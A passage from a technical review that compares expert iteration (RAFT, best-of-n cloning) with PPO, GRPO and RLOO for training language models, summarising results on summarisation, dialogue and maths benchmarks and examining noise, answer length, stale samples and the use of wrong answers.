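| REINFORCE with a baseline | 66 | 69 | 64 | 69 |
| GRPO | 65 | 75 | 63 | 68 |
| REINFORCE | 60 | 64 | 62 | 67 |
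| Best-of-n cloning | 64 | 68 | 52 | 58 |
| PPO | 54 | 58 | 57 | 59 |

On summaries, best-of-n cloning was within 2 points of REINFORCE with a baseline and 10 points ahead of PPO. On dialogue, it trailed REINFORCE with a baseline by 11 to 12 points and was slightly behind PPO. According to the smaller judge, it barely improved on the starting model.

Spangher and colleagues used only 200 prompts to compute each win rate, so a figure of 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A gap between two methods has to reach about 10 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The large deficit on dialogue meets this threshold, and PPO's deficit on summaries is borderline. The order of the top few methods on summaries is mostly due to chance.

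They also estimated that their judge was right only 70% of the time. If its mistakes are random, a model that is better on a share w of the prompts gets a measured win rate of 0.3 + 0.4w. A true win rate of 85% then appears as 64%, and a true gap of 25 points appears as 10. Random mistakes therefore make real differences look smaller and harder to detect with 200 prompts, but don't reverse them on average.

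The mistakes may not be random, though. Under this formula, even a model that was better on every prompt could score only 70%, yet GRPO scored 75%. Chance might explain this, but the judges and the reward model belong to the same model family, so they may share preferences that people don't have. The researchers also found that some high-reward models had collapsed into repeating the same output, including one that wrote a single word fragment over and over.

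The equal budgets don't fully settle the question about PPO either, because the researchers varied the sampling temperature as its third setting and didn't vary λ, which seems to have mattered so much in the 2024 study. For best-of-n cloning, they tried n = 2, 4 and 8. The best values were 4 for summaries and 2 for dialogue, so stronger selection didn't help at this model size. Most of the best configurations for the methods in the table used a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the rate in the earlier study.

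### An exception, and the role of length

*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has the most favourable result for expert iteration. The reward was a numerical score from a language model, not from a reward model trained on human choices, and GPT-4-Turbo judged the results. The table gives win rates against reference answers, averaged over three random seeds, each followed by the average answer length in characters.

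| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on best-of-n answers | 98.1%, 409 | 88.3%, 502 | 84.4%, 51 |
| RLOO | 80.2%, 162 | 88.3%, 379 | 84.6%, 49 |
| PPO | 65.9%, 146 | 72.9%, 185 | 82.2%, 29 |
| Direct advantage regression | 98.3%, 250 | 92.7%, 362 | 85.8%, 51 |

Fine-tuning on the best answers beat RLOO by about 18 points on summaries and tied with it on the other two tasks. But its summaries were two and a half times as long as RLOO's. A longer summary can include more of the original post, and judges often favour length, so the 18-point lead doesn't necessarily mean the model had become better at summarising.

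The last row shows the researchers' own method, a softer form of expert iteration. Like reward-weighted regression, it imitates every answer, with a weight that rises exponentially with the reward and is never negative. It also reduces an answer's weight if the policy already makes that answer much more likely than the reference model does. Before this correction, if the method's two regularisation coefficients add up to 1, an answer whose reward is one standard deviation above average gets e², or about 7.4, times the weight of one that is one standard deviation below.

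This method beat RLOO by 4.3 points on helpfulness with slightly shorter answers, so length can't explain that result. He and colleagues report that it also beat online RLHF methods when they used a reward model trained on human preferences. This is a good reason to doubt that an update must make bad answers less likely to be competitive. It also fits the noise test, in which RAFT did worse because it gave all the weight to one answer that might not be the best. But researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the alternatives, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

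Answer length also helps explain why PPO wins some comparisons and loses others. In the 2023 comparison that PPO won, answers averaged 278 characters for the starting model, 458 for expert iteration with n = 16, and 683 for PPO after 40 steps. The crowdworkers in that study preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time. In the two studies that report answer lengths and in which PPO lost badly, its answers were the shortest of any method. PPO's results may therefore partly reflect whether a particular implementation lengthens or shortens answers.

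Answer length is unlikely to explain all of PPO's lead. In the same study, best-of-128 answers were as long as PPO's, at 680 characters, and best-of-1024 answers were probably no shorter. Yet best-of-1024's win rate was 4.4 points lower than PPO's.

### The comparisons side by side

The margins below are differences in win rate, in percentage points. Those from the 2024 study use k = 4, and those from the study of seventeen algorithms cover both judges.

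| Study | Task and model | Source of reward | Expert iteration | RL algorithm | Winner and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | Instructions, LLaMA 7B | Reward model, human choices | Best of 16, one round | PPO | PPO by 9.4 |
| Dubois and colleagues | Instructions, LLaMA 7B | Reward model, simulated choices | Best of 16, one round | PPO | PPO by 4.9 |
| Mukobi and colleagues | Questions, LLaMA 7B | Reward model, human choices | SuperHF, best of 16, new answers at every step | PPO | SuperHF, on test reward and GPT-4's ratings |
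| Ahmadian and colleagues | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Reward model, human choices | RAFT, many rounds | RLOO | RLOO by 4.7 |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B | Reward model, human choices | RAFT, many rounds | RLOO | RLOO by 1.6 and 0.8 |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | All three settings | Reward model, human choices | RAFT, many rounds | PPO | RAFT by 5.6 to 31.3 |
| Spangher and colleagues | Summaries, Gemma 2B | Reward model, human choices | Best-of-n cloning | REINFORCE with a baseline | REINFORCE by 1 to 2 |
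| Spangher and colleagues | Dialogue, Gemma 2B | Reward model, human choices | Best-of-n cloning | REINFORCE with a baseline | REINFORCE by 11 to 12 |
| Spangher and colleagues | Both tasks, Gemma 2B | Reward model, human choices | Best-of-n cloning | PPO | Cloning by 10 on summaries, PPO by 1 to 5 on dialogue |
| He and colleagues | Summaries | Scores from a language model | Fine-tuning on best-of-n answers | RLOO | Expert iteration by 17.8, with much longer answers |
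| He and colleagues | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Scores from a language model | Fine-tuning on best-of-n answers | RLOO | Tie |

Whether PPO or expert iteration performs better depends on tuning and varies from study to study. In the 2024 study, a few changes to PPO raised its score on one task by 20 points. Any single one of these results mostly reflects the quality of one PPO implementation, so it doesn't prove that RL is better or worse than expert iteration.

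The advantage of RLOO and REINFORCE with a baseline over imitating the single best answer is more robust. With reward models trained on human preferences, these algorithms had the higher win rate in all ten comparisons, six in the 2024 study and four in the 2025 benchmark, even though the two research groups used different models, judges and learning rates. The size of the advantage is much less certain, since several of the margins are within the noise.

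Even this result covers only a narrow range of selection strengths. RAFT selected from at most four answers per prompt and best-of-n cloning from at most eight, whereas developers who rely on expert iteration often sample 16 or more and repeat the process. None of these studies compares a well-tuned RLOO with several rounds of expert iteration using the same large number of answers per prompt, which would be the most useful comparison for a developer choosing between them.

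## Which performs better when answers can be checked?

When a program checks the answers, published results range from expert iteration beating PPO by 18 points to PPO beating expert iteration by more than 15. In a test with hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems, a version of expert iteration that drew new answers for every batch scored within a point of GRPO. The most carefully controlled recent experiment trained on at most 100 problems. GRPO beat a single round of expert iteration there by 8 to 11 points, and running three rounds closed less than a third of the gap.

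When answers can be checked exactly, a gap between the methods comes from the optimiser and its settings, not from errors in the reward. The tests don't cover disagreement among labellers or open-ended requests with many acceptable answers.

### School mathematics with Llama 2

In 2024, Havrilla and colleagues compared expert iteration with PPO on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used GSM8K and SVAMP, another set of school word problems. On GSM8K they started either from a model fine-tuned on worked solutions or from one without this fine-tuning that got two examples in its prompt. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

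| Training | GSM8K after SFT, 7B | GSM8K after SFT, 13B | GSM8K without SFT, 7B | GSM8K without SFT, 13B | SVAMP without SFT, 7B | SVAMP without SFT, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41 | 48 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Expert iteration | 48 | 53 | 31 | 40 | 58 | 69 |
| PPO | 44 | 51 | 32 | 41 | 44 | 51 |

On GSM8K, the two methods were close. The test set has 1,319 questions, so a gap of less than about 4 points could be due to chance, and only one of the four gaps reaches that size. On SVAMP, expert iteration led by 14 and 18 points, far more than chance would explain.

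PPO's settings may have contributed to the SVAMP result. When PPO started from a model without SFT, sampling at a high temperature often made training collapse, so the researchers lowered the temperature to 0.2, while expert iteration sampled at 1.0. PPO's answers to a question would therefore have been very similar, giving it fewer chances to find a new solution. The researchers thought that changing the temperature during training would probably have helped. But PPO used the same low temperature on GSM8K without SFT and matched expert iteration there, so temperature can't be the whole explanation.

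After SFT, PPO reached its best accuracy on GSM8K with about 60,000 generated answers, while expert iteration used roughly ten times as many. Both took about a day because PPO needed more memory, so it generated answers more slowly and trained on smaller batches. Much of the difference in answers came from expert iteration generating 96 per question in every round. With only four per question, and starting without SFT, expert iteration took more rounds but needed no more answers in total than PPO, which peaked after about 30,000. Expert iteration's final accuracy was a few points lower than with 96 answers per question.

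Havrilla and colleagues also gave PPO a reward for each step that matched a reference solution, which a filter on whole answers can't easily use. When PPO followed SFT, accuracy went from 44% to 43% for the smaller model and from 51% to 50% for the larger one. In another variant, PPO trained only on its few highest-scoring answers to each question, which made its data more like expert iteration's. Most settings of this variant did worse than ordinary PPO.

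They attribute the similar results to a lack of exploration in both methods. Both mostly make the model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find. When trained further after SFT, the 7B model solved 80% of problems in at least one of 96 attempts with expert iteration and 77% with PPO. A model given half the usual amount of SFT and no further training reached 76%. If both methods are limited to solutions the starting model can already produce, a more sophisticated optimiser can add little.

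### Small models trained from scratch

Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, got the opposite result with much smaller models. They pretrained the models themselves, at 150 million and 1 billion parameters, so that they knew every dataset used. They then trained the models on GSM8K questions with PPO, GRPO or expert iteration.

In the clearest example, PPO brought a 150-million-parameter model to 60% on GSM8K, while expert iteration was still below 45% after three rounds. The model's pretraining included eight passes over TinyGSM, a set of 12.3 million synthetic school problems with solutions in Python. Expert iteration also trailed PPO on the other pretraining mixtures where it was tried. The 1-billion-parameter models had only two rounds of expert iteration, and their accuracy improved slightly.

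Expert iteration did worse than PPO despite drawing more samples. It drew 64 answers per question in each of three rounds, or 192 in all, while PPO drew eight in each of ten passes through the questions, or 80. A poor learning rate is unlikely to explain the result, since the researchers tried four rates in the first round and found differences of only 1 to 2 points.

Zhao and colleagues suspect the cause was the way they ran the rounds. Each round drew answers from the newest model but fine-tuned the original base model on them. If the model learned to imitate the selected answers perfectly, those answers alone would determine the result, and the starting model wouldn't matter. But two passes over the data fall well short of perfect imitation, so each round had to repeat work the previous one had done.

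Changes in answer style fit this account. Some of the base models had learned three styles of solution, two in code and one in prose. Under PPO, a small model trained on all three switched almost entirely to one style within the first pass through the questions, and its accuracy rose fastest at the same time. Expert iteration changed the mix only a little. But the model that reached 60% had been trained on only one of the three styles, so switching between them can't explain the gap there.

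The restarts alone can't explain the gap either, because Havrilla and colleagues also restarted every round and their expert iteration kept up with PPO. Their models were nearly 50 times as large or more, and their PPO settings differed too. The *Echo Chamber* result is therefore good evidence that this version of expert iteration can fall far behind PPO, but poor evidence about larger models.

### New answers for every batch

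*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, groups rejection-sampling fine-tuning and GRPO in one family of methods. It distinguishes offline training, which uses answers sampled beforehand, from online training, which samples them as the policy changes. A single round of expert iteration is offline. RAFT with small batches is nearly as online as GRPO, so comparing those two mostly tests the effect of discarding wrong answers.

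Xiong and colleagues made this comparison in 2025 using about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration, RAFT and GRPO sampled four new answers to each of 1,024 problems. The researchers tuned each algorithm separately. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems and 16 answers per problem. RAFT++ is RAFT with PPO's probability ratios and clipping.

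| Training | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE without a baseline | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ finished 0.2 points behind GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 behind on Llama. On Qwen, it improved the score by 32.5 points, compared with 32.7 for GRPO, without training on any wrong answers. Plain RAFT was 4.0 points behind GRPO on Qwen and 2.5 behind on Llama, but close to PPO. The table has no margins of error, so differences of a point or less mean little.

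This result depended on clipping. When Xiong and colleagues added the ratios to RAFT without clipping them, the method did worse than plain RAFT. They suggest that large ratios, even if rare, produce updates that destabilise training. With human preferences, by contrast, Ahmadian and colleagues found that turning clipping off made no meaningful difference.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, reports similar patterns in a small study with a 1-billion-parameter model. Hou trained four variants of GRPO on GSM8K, generating new answers at every step. One variant reinforced only above-average answers, as RAFT does when the reward is right-or-wrong. All four averaged between 49.7% and 53.7% accuracy. In a separate test, making 32 updates on each batch lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6.3 points without clipping and had no measurable effect with clipping. The study had only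 two runs per setting, too few to rank the variants.

Whether RAFT++ or GRPO performs better also depends on when training stops. RAFT++ learned faster for roughly the first 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to RAFT++'s answers becoming less varied, which gave it fewer new solutions to learn from. A developer with little compute for training might well have preferred RAFT++.

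### Prompts with no correct answer

Xiong and colleagues then changed one feature at a time on the Llama model to find out why GRPO beat the simpler REINFORCE. Their REINFORCE gave each correct answer a weight of 1 and each wrong answer a weight of −1. If all four answers to a prompt are wrong, this update lowers the probability of all four, with no correct answer to shift that probability to. GRPO gives all four answers a weight of zero in that case.

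Dropping these all-wrong prompts from REINFORCE raised the training reward considerably, but dropping only the all-correct prompts did little. With both kinds removed, REINFORCE averaged 56.4% on Qwen and 28.5% on Llama, slightly above GRPO on both, and dividing by the standard deviation added hardly anything. The researchers conclude that GRPO's lead over REINFORCE comes mainly from discarding all-wrong prompts.

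This explanation is probably incomplete. Subtracting the group's average reward also gives every answer a weight of zero when all the answers to a prompt are wrong, so it should have helped for the same reason. But in the same tests, that change alone didn't improve the reward and moved the model further from its starting point. The two changes treat prompts with both right and wrong answers differently, so the weights on those prompts must matter too.

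RAFT avoids the problem because it never trains on wrong answers. This may be why plain RAFT beat plain REINFORCE by 1.7 points on Llama, although it lost by 1.6 on Qwen. Wrong answers can evidently hurt an RL algorithm that uses them badly, and one that used them well beat RAFT++ by less than a point.

### A pre-registered test on 100 problems

GRPO learns only from prompts that produce both right and wrong answers, so it concentrates on problems of intermediate difficulty. If that selection explains its success, expert iteration should match it when trained on the same problems. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) tested this, fixing the hypotheses and the criterion for success before training. A difference counted only if it exceeded twice the variation between repeated runs and was in the same direction on a separate set of harder problems.

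The task was a synthetic puzzle whose answer was a single whole number. In one problem, the solver takes the integers from 3 to 51, keeps the even ones, then keeps those divisible by 8, squares them, reverses the digits of each square and finds the median, using the lower of the two middle values if the count is even. The six remaining numbers become 46, 652, 675, 4201, 61 and 4032, so the answer is 652.

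Chaudhry first drew eight answers to each problem from the untrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base. A problem counted as easy if at least six were correct and as hard if at most one was. There were three training sets:

- 100 easy problems
- 100 mixed problems, about a third each easy, medium and hard
- the 73 mixed problems that the model had solved at least once but not every time, called the curated set

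Expert iteration drew 192 answers per problem from the untrained model, removed incorrect and duplicate answers, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. GRPO ran for 300 steps, with eight problems per step and eight answers per problem. This gave 19,200 answers, the same total as expert iteration on the easy and mixed sets. Both methods used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

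The tuning favoured expert iteration. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes for each of three training sets, while GRPO used a single recipe from an earlier study. The search gives only weak evidence about which setting was best, because each run was scored on 100 problems. That gives a standard error of almost 5 points, and the scores ranged only from 57% to 67%. Still, a much better setting is unlikely to have been among those tried.

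The table gives greedy accuracy on 300 new problems, in per cent, averaged over three runs. The untrained model scored 67.3%.

| Training problems | Expert iteration, one round | GRPO | GRPO's lead, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 (4.8 to 12.1) |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 (4.8 to 13.7) |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 (6.7 to 15.1) |

All three leads met the criterion, but only the comparison on the curated set was pre-registered. Chaudhry added the other two after seeing the test results. On the curated set, GRPO sampled 19,200 answers and expert iteration only 14,016. The extra answers don't explain GRPO's lead, which was nearly as large where both methods sampled the same number.

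One round of expert iteration hardly changed greedy accuracy, so GRPO's lead over expert iteration is about the same size as GRPO's improvement over the untrained model. Expert iteration did raise accuracy on answers sampled at a temperature of 1, from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. Better formatting could explain that gain, since a GRPO control run that rewarded any clearly stated final answer, right or wrong, raised sampled accuracy to 60.3%. With the real reward, GRPO raised it to between 70% and 77%.

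Most of GRPO's improvement came from hard problems. The untrained model solved 29% of them. After expert iteration it solved between 23% and 30%, and after GRPO it solved 41% with easy training problems, 53% with curated ones and 58% with mixed ones. Expert iteration had few answers to hard problems to learn from. In the mixed set, 34 of the 100 problems were hard, but only 595 of the 7,961 answers it trained on came from them. Limiting the number of answers per problem, as ReST-EM does, might have narrowed the gap.

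### Better problems or more rounds

Chaudhry had predicted that the curated set would let expert iteration recover most of GRPO's lead, but expert iteration scored 2.7 points lower with it than with the full mixed set. That difference is too small to show that curation lowers accuracy, since running the same trained model on a different machine changed accuracy by up to 2.3 points. But the result is evidence against the idea that GRPO's lead comes simply from better problem selection.

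GRPO gained nothing from curation either, because it already filters out groups of answers that all get the same reward. On the mixed set, the share of these groups rose from 26–29% in the first 25 steps to 61–70% in the last 25. A fixed list of problems can't adapt in this way, since a problem of intermediate difficulty for the untrained model may be easy halfway through training. GRPO then stops learning from that problem, while expert iteration keeps training on its answers.

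Another possible reason expert iteration lost is that all its answers came from the untrained model. To test this, Chaudhry ran three rounds on the curated set, with 64 answers per problem in each. Unlike in *Echo Chamber*, each round sampled answers from the latest model and continued training it. Accuracy rose 3.2 points to 70.1%, which cut GRPO's lead from 10.9 points to 7.7.

The 3.2-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of newer answers, because the three-round version also took more training steps and used more correct answers. The gain is also only slightly larger than the variation between machines. The three-round version reused the settings chosen for a single round, including a learning rate one fifth of GRPO's, so a better-tuned version with more rounds might recover more.

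Neither method increased the number of problems that the model could solve with many attempts. The untrained model solved 98.0% of 100 test problems at least once in 64 attempts. The figure was 94.0–96.3% after one round of expert iteration, 96.7% after three rounds and 95.7–96.7% after GRPO. However, the untrained model failed on only two problems, so this test could hardly have detected whether training expanded the model's abilities. It does show that GRPO's gains came from problems that the untrained model already solved occasionally.

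### How far Chaudhry's result reaches

Answers that reached 4,352 tokens counted as wrong, and GRPO's models wrote longer answers. After training on mixed problems, GRPO's models hit this limit on 8.7% of test problems, compared with 2.0% for expert iteration. Chaudhry's protocol flags any run above 5% as unfit to be a headline result as it stands, and every GRPO run on the mixed and curated sets exceeded 5%. However, the limit lowers GRPO's scores more than expert iteration's, and GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points if every cut-off answer from expert iteration counted as right and every one from GRPO as wrong.

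On the harder problems, GRPO's models hit the limit 26% to 48% of the time, so its leads of 3.0 to 8.3 points are hard to interpret. Chaudhry later doubled the limit for the models trained on the curated set. GRPO then led by 15.0 points on the ordinary test and by 11.5 on the harder one. This check was exploratory, and some answers still reached the new limit.

Even an exact check works only if the program reads the answer correctly. An early version of Chaudhry's program rejected common formats, such as bold type, and marked 3,326 correct answers as wrong in a run of 49,600 answers. Chaudhry fixed this before training began. Otherwise, a method could have gained points just by teaching the model the expected format.

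The gap was much smaller on school mathematics. On 500 GSM8K problems, the untrained model scored 88.0%, the expert-iteration models 91–92% and the GRPO models about 93%. The GRPO run that rewarded only the format of the answer did about as well as the other GRPO runs, at 93.2%. The large advantage on the puzzles therefore carried over to GSM8K only weakly, if at all, although the untrained model's high score left little room for improvement.

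The experiment used one base model and at most 100 training problems, all the same kind of synthetic puzzle. Xiong and colleagues had about 860,000 problems, and their RAFT drew new answers in every iteration, so the two results don't contradict each other. Samineni and colleagues also drew new answers from the current policy, and got mixed results from training on correct answers alone.

The methods in Chaudhry's comparison also differed in several ways. GRPO learned from wrong answers, updated its sampling policy 300 times and, on the curated set, used a higher learning rate. On its page for a supervised method that also trains on wrong answers, NVIDIA attributes the gap between supervised learning and RL to how they use those answers. Chaudhry's data can't confirm or rule this out, because none of the runs drew new answers at every step while discarding the wrong ones.

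## Why do the experiments disagree?

Most head-to-head comparisons change several things at once. Compared with expert iteration, the RL method usually trains on more recent answers, learns from rejected ones and weights prompts differently, and it may be better or worse tuned. A few studies vary these factors separately, although some use related methods such as DPO instead of PPO or GRPO.

### Fresh answers

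*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) classifies methods by whether they draw new answers during training and whether they lower the probability of any answers.

| | Lowers some answers | Only raises answers |
|---|---|---|
| Draws new answers during training | PPO, REINFORCE | Repeated expert iteration |
| Uses a fixed set of answers | DPO, IPO | One round of best-of-n cloning |

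To test the effect of new answers alone, they built an artificial task in which each answer was a string of ten tokens and the exact reward was known. They trained with repeated best-of-n selection, kept the total number of samples fixed and varied how many the policy drew at a time. Small batches from recent versions of the policy led to faster learning and higher rewards than large batches. The difference was much smaller when the starting model already tended to give the best answers.

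Language models showed the same pattern. In one test, the reward favoured very short answers, which the starting model rarely wrote. PPO used 64 answers per update and generated between 64 and 256 at a time. When it generated 256, the last of the four updates used answers from a model three updates old, and even this short delay slowed learning. When the reward favoured answers of average length, the delay made no clear difference.

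The researchers also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on instructions from AlpacaFarm and scored it with a reward model as a proxy for human preferences. Larger batches, which make the answers used in training less fresh, lowered the reward for both REINFORCE and reward-weighted regression, which trains the model only by imitation. Fresh answers therefore help expert iteration as well as RL.

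By this account, a single round of expert iteration should do well if the starting model already gives good answers fairly often, and poorly if it rarely does. Tajwar and colleagues expect good answers to be rare in most human-preference tasks, because people tend to prefer longer answers than the starting model writes. The AlpacaFarm comparison is consistent with this, since PPO lengthened answers considerably and one round of expert iteration barely helped.

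They also varied how many times they updated the model on each answer. PPO did about as well with eight updates per answer as with one. Best-of-n imitation improved from one to two updates but got worse with many more. Their explanation is that clipping stops PPO from learning from answers that have become too outdated, while imitation keeps moving the policy back towards the older version that wrote them.

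### How old can an answer be?

Newer work examines this because many RL systems now generate answers on some machines while training on others. This avoids waiting for the longest answer in each batch, but the answers then come from an older version of the model. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), training used only answers from models at most k updates old, and a larger k slowed early learning. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that raising the number of updates per batch from 4 to 16 lowered the accuracy of GRPO and two of its variants on Qwen3-8B-Base.

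Corrections can remove much of this damage. *GAC* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B with answers 16 updates old. With its correction, the model averaged 53.7% accuracy, against 53.8% with fresh answers. Other methods designed for old answers scored 4 to 5 points lower. When the answers were 32 updates old, GRPO without correction collapsed.

The number of updates since an answer was generated doesn't fully measure its age, because a model changes more per update when the learning rate is higher. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both the learning rate and the number of updates, S, between refreshes of the model that generates the answers. In Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the highest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to 1/S. If that rate is 10⁻⁶ at S = 4, it is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ at S = 16. Two studies can therefore disagree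 about whether training on old answers causes collapse just because their learning rates differ. A short run can also miss a collapse, since unstable runs often improve for a while first.

Expert iteration makes far more than 16 updates on one set of answers without collapsing in this way. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces GRPO's collapse to tokens from wrong answers that training keeps pushing down after the current policy has already made them much less likely. Expert iteration has no such updates, which may be why it doesn't collapse. Old answers can make RL unstable, but they mainly make expert iteration stop improving.

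### Successes, failures and both

When rewards are either right or wrong, training on successes and training on failures initially move the model in the same direction on average. The two methods would stay identical throughout training if every update used unlimited fresh samples.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested how much they differ in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH problems, sampling eight new answers per problem in each batch. One version learned only from correct answers, much like RAFT with frequent sampling, and another learned only from wrong ones. The table gives pass@k in per cent.

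| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 8 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, successes at one tenth weight | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

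For a single attempt on MATH, training on successes alone was 2.2 points behind GRPO. With eight or more attempts, it did worse than no training. The AIME results are much noisier, since one problem is worth 3.3 points at k = 256, but training on successes alone had the best single-attempt score there. A study that reports only pass@1 can therefore find the methods nearly equal where a study of pass@k finds a large gap.

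The results also depend on the base model. Training Qwen3-4B on successes gave no improvement, while training it on failures alone brought it to 94.0% on MATH with one attempt per problem, and GRPO brought it to 93.9%.

### Why failures matter with few samples

A small example shows how two methods with the same average update can lead to different results. A model gives correct answers A and B 25% of the time each and a wrong answer W 50% of the time. As in the earlier example, it stores one number per answer. The table shows the probabilities after one update with a step size of 1.

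| | A | B | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| After raising A | 51.5% | 19.0% | 29.5% |
| After lowering W | 34.0% | 34.0% | 32.1% |

Raising A and lowering W increase the chance of a correct answer by a similar amount. Lowering W raises A and B equally, but raising A makes B less likely, even though B is also correct. Over many draws this would average out, because the model would draw B as often as A. With only a few draws it doesn't, and after the update that raises A, the next correct answer is A 73% of the time. Random differences between correct answers can then grow until the model rarely gives B.

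Zhu and colleagues give a similar explanation at the level of tokens. Lowering the probability of a wrong token raises the probabilities of the alternatives in proportion to their existing values. This works well only if the right alternatives already have a reasonable probability, so Zhu and colleagues recommend their weighted method for models with strong prior knowledge, such as Qwen.

Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT++ can get some of this benefit without training on wrong answers. It did better late in training when they raised PPO's upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets unlikely tokens in correct answers gain more probability in each batch. So part of GRPO's late advantage over RAFT++ may come from keeping answers varied rather than from information that only wrong answers contain.

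Xiong and colleagues also found that prompts with only wrong answers harm REINFORCE, which seems to contradict the success of training on failures alone. The results may differ because such prompts were probably far more common in their test. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a pass@8 of 88.4% on MATH, so all eight answers are wrong on about 12% of problems. Xiong and colleagues drew four answers per problem from a Llama model that averaged 13.1% accuracy. If its training problems were as hard as its test problems, all four answers would be wrong at least 57% of the time.

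### Which part of a wrong answer was wrong?

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, found that the value of incorrect solutions depends on how training uses them. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on new mathematics problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini. They then ran one round of expert iteration, drawing 100 solutions per problem from the fine-tuned model and keeping at most four correct ones. This improved accuracy as much as doubling the number of problems.

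Adding wrong solutions through ordinary DPO, which compares a whole correct solution with a whole wrong one, gave no improvement over the original fine-tuning. A version that located the mistake worked much better:

1. Draw eight wrong solutions to a problem.
2. After each step of a wrong solution, sample several continuations to estimate the chance that at least one of five reaches the right answer.
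3. Cut the solution off at the first step where this chance is lowest.
4. Train with DPO to prefer the correct solution to the shortened wrong one.

The gain was equivalent to having eight times as many problems, which reduces errors by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. These reductions are modest because the error rate fell slowly with more data, in proportion to about D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the number of problems. The factor of eight doesn't count the computation for the extra continuations.

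Setlur and colleagues prove that an idealised form of this training is equivalent to imitating every step with a weight that rises exponentially with the step's advantage. These weights are never negative, so failures can help by showing which steps matter, even if the update never directly lowers an answer's probability. This fits the strong results of direct advantage regression, which also uses only positive weights.

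The DPO results come from fixed pairs of answers, so they don't show that whole-answer penalties fail in GRPO. GRPO compares many fresh answers, and the rewards and penalties on steps that right and wrong solutions share partly cancel out. In Tajwar and colleagues' artificial task, adding a penalty on rejected answers greatly improved best-of-n imitation, even without new samples. They also found that language models trained only on preferred answers often became more likely to produce the rejected ones too, presumably because the two share much of their text.

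### Easy and hard prompts

Keeping every correct answer favours easy prompts, and capping the number kept per prompt reduces this bias. The table shows what share of the selected answers comes from each of four problems, assuming 100 draws per problem.

| Chance of solving the problem | Keep every correct answer | Keep at most four | Keep at most one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 31% | 28% |
| 50% | 33% | 31% | 28% |
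| 10% | 7% | 31% | 28% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 8% | 17% |

A cap makes the first three problems count equally but helps less with the hardest one, because there is often no correct answer to keep. Yao and colleagues instead average over each prompt's accepted answers, so they discard none. The name RAFT doesn't always refer to the same rule. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) describes RAFT as keeping one answer per prompt, whereas Xiong and colleagues keep every correct one.

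The first update matches the plain policy gradient, so the surplus of easy answers doesn't distort it. The surplus matters more as the model trains on the same answers repeatedly. When Setlur and colleagues kept the problems fixed and increased the number of selected solutions from 10,000 to 50,000, accuracy levelled off on MATH and eventually fell on GSM8K. They attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong or irrelevant step. To check, they inserted such steps into correct solutions, and a model trained on the altered solutions did worse than the model that had generated the data. A cap limits how many of these flawed solutions enter the training set, but doesn't identify them.

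The mix is unlikely to explain most of GRPO's lead, since removing easy problems had little effect in the tests by Chaudhry and by Xiong and colleagues. However, neither test isolates the effect of a cap, which changes the weights without removing problems.

### Weak opponents

The result can depend on which RLHF algorithm expert iteration is compared with. In Ahmadian and colleagues' Llama dialogue test, the same RAFT model easily beat PPO but nearly tied with RLOO. The version of expert iteration also matters. In Xiong and colleagues' Qwen tests, plain RAFT nearly tied with PPO, while RAFT++ beat PPO by 3.6 points.

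A single round is often a weak form of expert iteration. PPO beat the single-round version in the AlpacaFarm comparison but lost to SuperHF, which draws new answers for every update. These two studies differ in other ways, but Chaudhry's three-round test also suggests that more rounds help expert iteration without guaranteeing that it matches PPO.

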